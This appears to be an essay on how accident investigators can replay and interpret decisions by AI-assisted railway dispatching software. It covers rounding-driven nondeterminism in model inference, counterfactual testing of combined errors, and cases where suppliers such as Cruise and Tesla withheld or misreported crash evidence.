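Two runs of the same software on the same inputs can give different answers if the decision is close enough. Suppose E needs 8 minutes in the section. If E goes first, F waits 4 + 8 = 12 minutes. If F goes first, E's weighted wait is 8 × 1.5 = 12. The two orders tie, so a tiny rounding error can determine which one the software chooses.

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might calculate E's 8 minutes from 7.9 minutes on the main stretch and 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 minutes on three short pieces of track.

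- If it adds from left to right, 4 + 7.9 makes 11.9. Adding 0.04 makes 11.94, which it rounds back to 11.9, and the other short pieces disappear in the same way. The total is 11.9, so E goes first.
- If it adds the short pieces together first, they make 0.1, and the total is 12.0. The orders now tie, and if the software breaks ties in favour of the earlier arrival, F goes first.

Keeping only three digits is realistic. Ordinary programs often keep about 16, but many neural networks save time and memory by using a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of addition can change the result of even a sum as simple as 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2.

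Parallel hardware makes this more likely, because it divides a long sum among many processing units and then combines the partial results. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, whom Willison quotes, argued in September 2025 that a language model's answers vary mainly because the number of requests a server handles together changes with demand, which changes how the hardware groups its sums. People often attribute the variation instead to the units finishing in a different order each time. Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports the laboratory's figures for one large model, which gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word.

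Dispatching networks rely on the same kind of arithmetic. If one server processed requests from several control areas in a batch, the order of two nearly tied trains could depend on how many other areas sent a request at that moment. An investigator who replayed the decision without the rest of the batch might get the other order.

Rounding cannot plausibly explain every mismatch. At the junction, with E's time at 6 minutes, the two orders differ by 2, so if a replay of that simple calculation put F first, investigators should suspect that it used the wrong version or settings.

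### Making AI systems repeatable

Setting the random seed doesn't solve the rounding problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the arithmetic is repeatable only if the server processes a request the same way regardless of what else is in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab made every request repeatable by rewriting the basic operations so that they always add in the same order. This restricts every request, including those that nobody will need to replay. *LLM-42* (2026) describes an alternative that generates text in the usual fast way, checks it, and goes back to correct any mismatch. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need to be repeatable, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The most recent method, *BlockLock* (2026), fixes the batch size and the layout of the computation for each installation. It protects only selected requests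 and runs on standard software.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact repeatability is an engineering problem that developers can solve, not a fundamental limit. That seems right for a railway that controls its own computers. A dispatching system produces far fewer outputs than a public chatbot, so a railway could reasonably require every dispatching decision to be repeatable.

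However, the investigator may need the original type of hardware. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an exact comparison is simple if the model, the program that runs it and the device stay the same, but real services often use several kinds of each. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with two programs that each reproduce their own results exactly but give different results from each other. If a railway replaces its processors a year after an accident, it should therefore keep one of the old ones, or at least replay a sample of old decisions on the new ones before disposing of the old.

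If a replay can't be repeated exactly, investigators can run it many times. If E goes first in 60 of 100 independent runs, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Investigators could then usefully report that the decision might have gone either way.

### From replay to a cause

A perfect replay of the junction decision produces "E first" every time but doesn't show why. Investigators would get the same result whether the software had responded to E's running time, its arrival or its priority. To find the reason, they have to change the inputs and see whether the decision changes, as in a counterfactual explanation. When they enter the missing speed restriction, the software puts F first, so the omission did affect the decision.

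Asking whether a decision would have changed without a particular error is a good test of causation, but it can fail when there are two errors. Suppose somebody had also set the weight of an express minute to 2 instead of 1.5.

| What investigators correct | Cost of E first | Cost of F first | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 16 | E first |
| Only the speed restriction | 15 | 16 | E first |
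| Only the weight | 10 | 12 | E first |
| Both | 15 | 12 | F first |

Correcting either error alone does not change the decision, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The railway's data team and the people who set the weight could then blame each other's error, each citing a correct replay as evidence. Investigators who find more than one error should therefore also test them in combination.

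These experiments show how the decision depended on its inputs. They don't show why the model learned to respond to those inputs as it does, or why the restriction was missing. To find that out, investigators have to interview the engineers and examine how restrictions reach the software, much as RAIB had to examine how Ansaldo wrote its requirements.

### Whether another decision would have prevented the harm

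If F had gone first, it would have cleared the section at 10:12 and its driver would not have passed that signal at red, so this collision would not have happened. But E would have waited 8 minutes at its own signal, where its driver might have made a similar mistake. To conclude that sending F first was safer, investigators would need evidence that E's driver was less likely to make such a mistake than F's driver was. They might have some, because E's wait would have matched the plan, whereas F's lasted 5 minutes longer than its driver expected.

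It is even harder to say whether a better screen would have helped. Suppose the screen had shown the 6-minute running time. If the dispatcher had an 80 percent chance of noticing the error and then a 90 percent chance of reaching the signaller in time, the chance of avoiding the collision would have been 72 percent. If the chance of noticing were 30 percent, that figure would fall to 27 percent. A simulator can calculate train movements to the second, but not the chance that a dispatcher notices an error, and most of the experiments on AI advice in control rooms did not measure it.

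The same difficulty arises in aviation. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that the airliner's collision warning system worked as designed, but that its altitude limits prevented it from telling the crew how to avoid the helicopter. The NTSB also worked out that better equipment would have given its first alert 59 seconds before the collision and its second alert 35 seconds before.

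Investigators can calculate the time of the first alert from recorded flight paths. To calculate the time of the second, they must assume how the crew would have responded to the first, because a turn would have changed the flight path. Whether the alerts would have prevented the collision depends on how quickly the crew would have found the other aircraft and what they would have done next. Investigators should state the response they assumed and show how their conclusion changes with a slower response.

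In Hong Kong, an independent software audit that MTR had expected in February 2019 was late. EMSD wrote that the audit might have revealed the programming error if it had finished on time, but EMSD's own consultants thought it might still have missed the error.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

Investigators depended heavily on the supplier in both railway cases. Hitachi's engineers chose the initial tests of the Cambrian software, carried them out and reported their conclusions to RAIB, which then asked for more. Brown lists the reasons for this dependence, including that rail investigators typically have no experience of software development and no facilities to test the software themselves. RAIB says that everyone cooperated freely. It could also compare the laboratory results with what a Network Rail technician had seen on the day, which gave it some protection against an answer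 that suited the supplier.

EMSD was more independent. The supplier, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, owned two of the three simulator sites in Hong Kong and Toronto, but the tests with the actual control computers took place at an MTR station. EMSD also hired three outside experts and interviewed 27 of the supplier's staff. In its public summary, EMSD told MTR not to rely too much on its contractor, which is good advice for investigators too.

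A company's account of an accident can omit important facts, as Cruise's did after a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which ran over her and stopped. The driverless car failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Staff tried to show the regulator a video that included the dragging, but that part didn't play. They sent a copy the same day, but the company never corrected its report, even in a follow-up ten days after the crash. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

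To learn about the dragging, the regulator needed a complete account of what the car did, not an understanding of its neural networks. More than 100 Cruise employees already had that account before the company's first meetings with officials, according to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but they couldn't determine conclusively which video the company had shown to California's motor vehicle department. They also couldn't tell which photographs people had looked at in the database on the crash, only who had opened it.

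A supplier may also say the data don't exist. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company said it didn't have key data, which a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered from a chip in the car. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla later told the court it had held the data on its own servers all along. The plaintiffs got the evidence because a copy existed outside the company's control.

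The railway's own copy of a dispatching system's records should include the model and enough software to run it. Investigators should choose which cases to replay. If they have to use the supplier's laboratory, they should watch the tests and keep the raw results.

Investigators also need the evidence to survive the first few hours, while staff are trying to get trains moving again. After the Cambrian failure, RAIB recommended better ways to capture and keep data from software failures across the industry. The ORR closed that recommendation in 2024, but its reasons mostly concern a library of case studies, and Network Rail had left data retention to separate work on how railways specify new systems. Staff at Machynlleth could have preserved the database and the event log by copying both before deleting anything. Copying them would have delayed trains a little longer, so staff under pressure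 are unlikely to do it unless their instructions for restoring service make it the first step.
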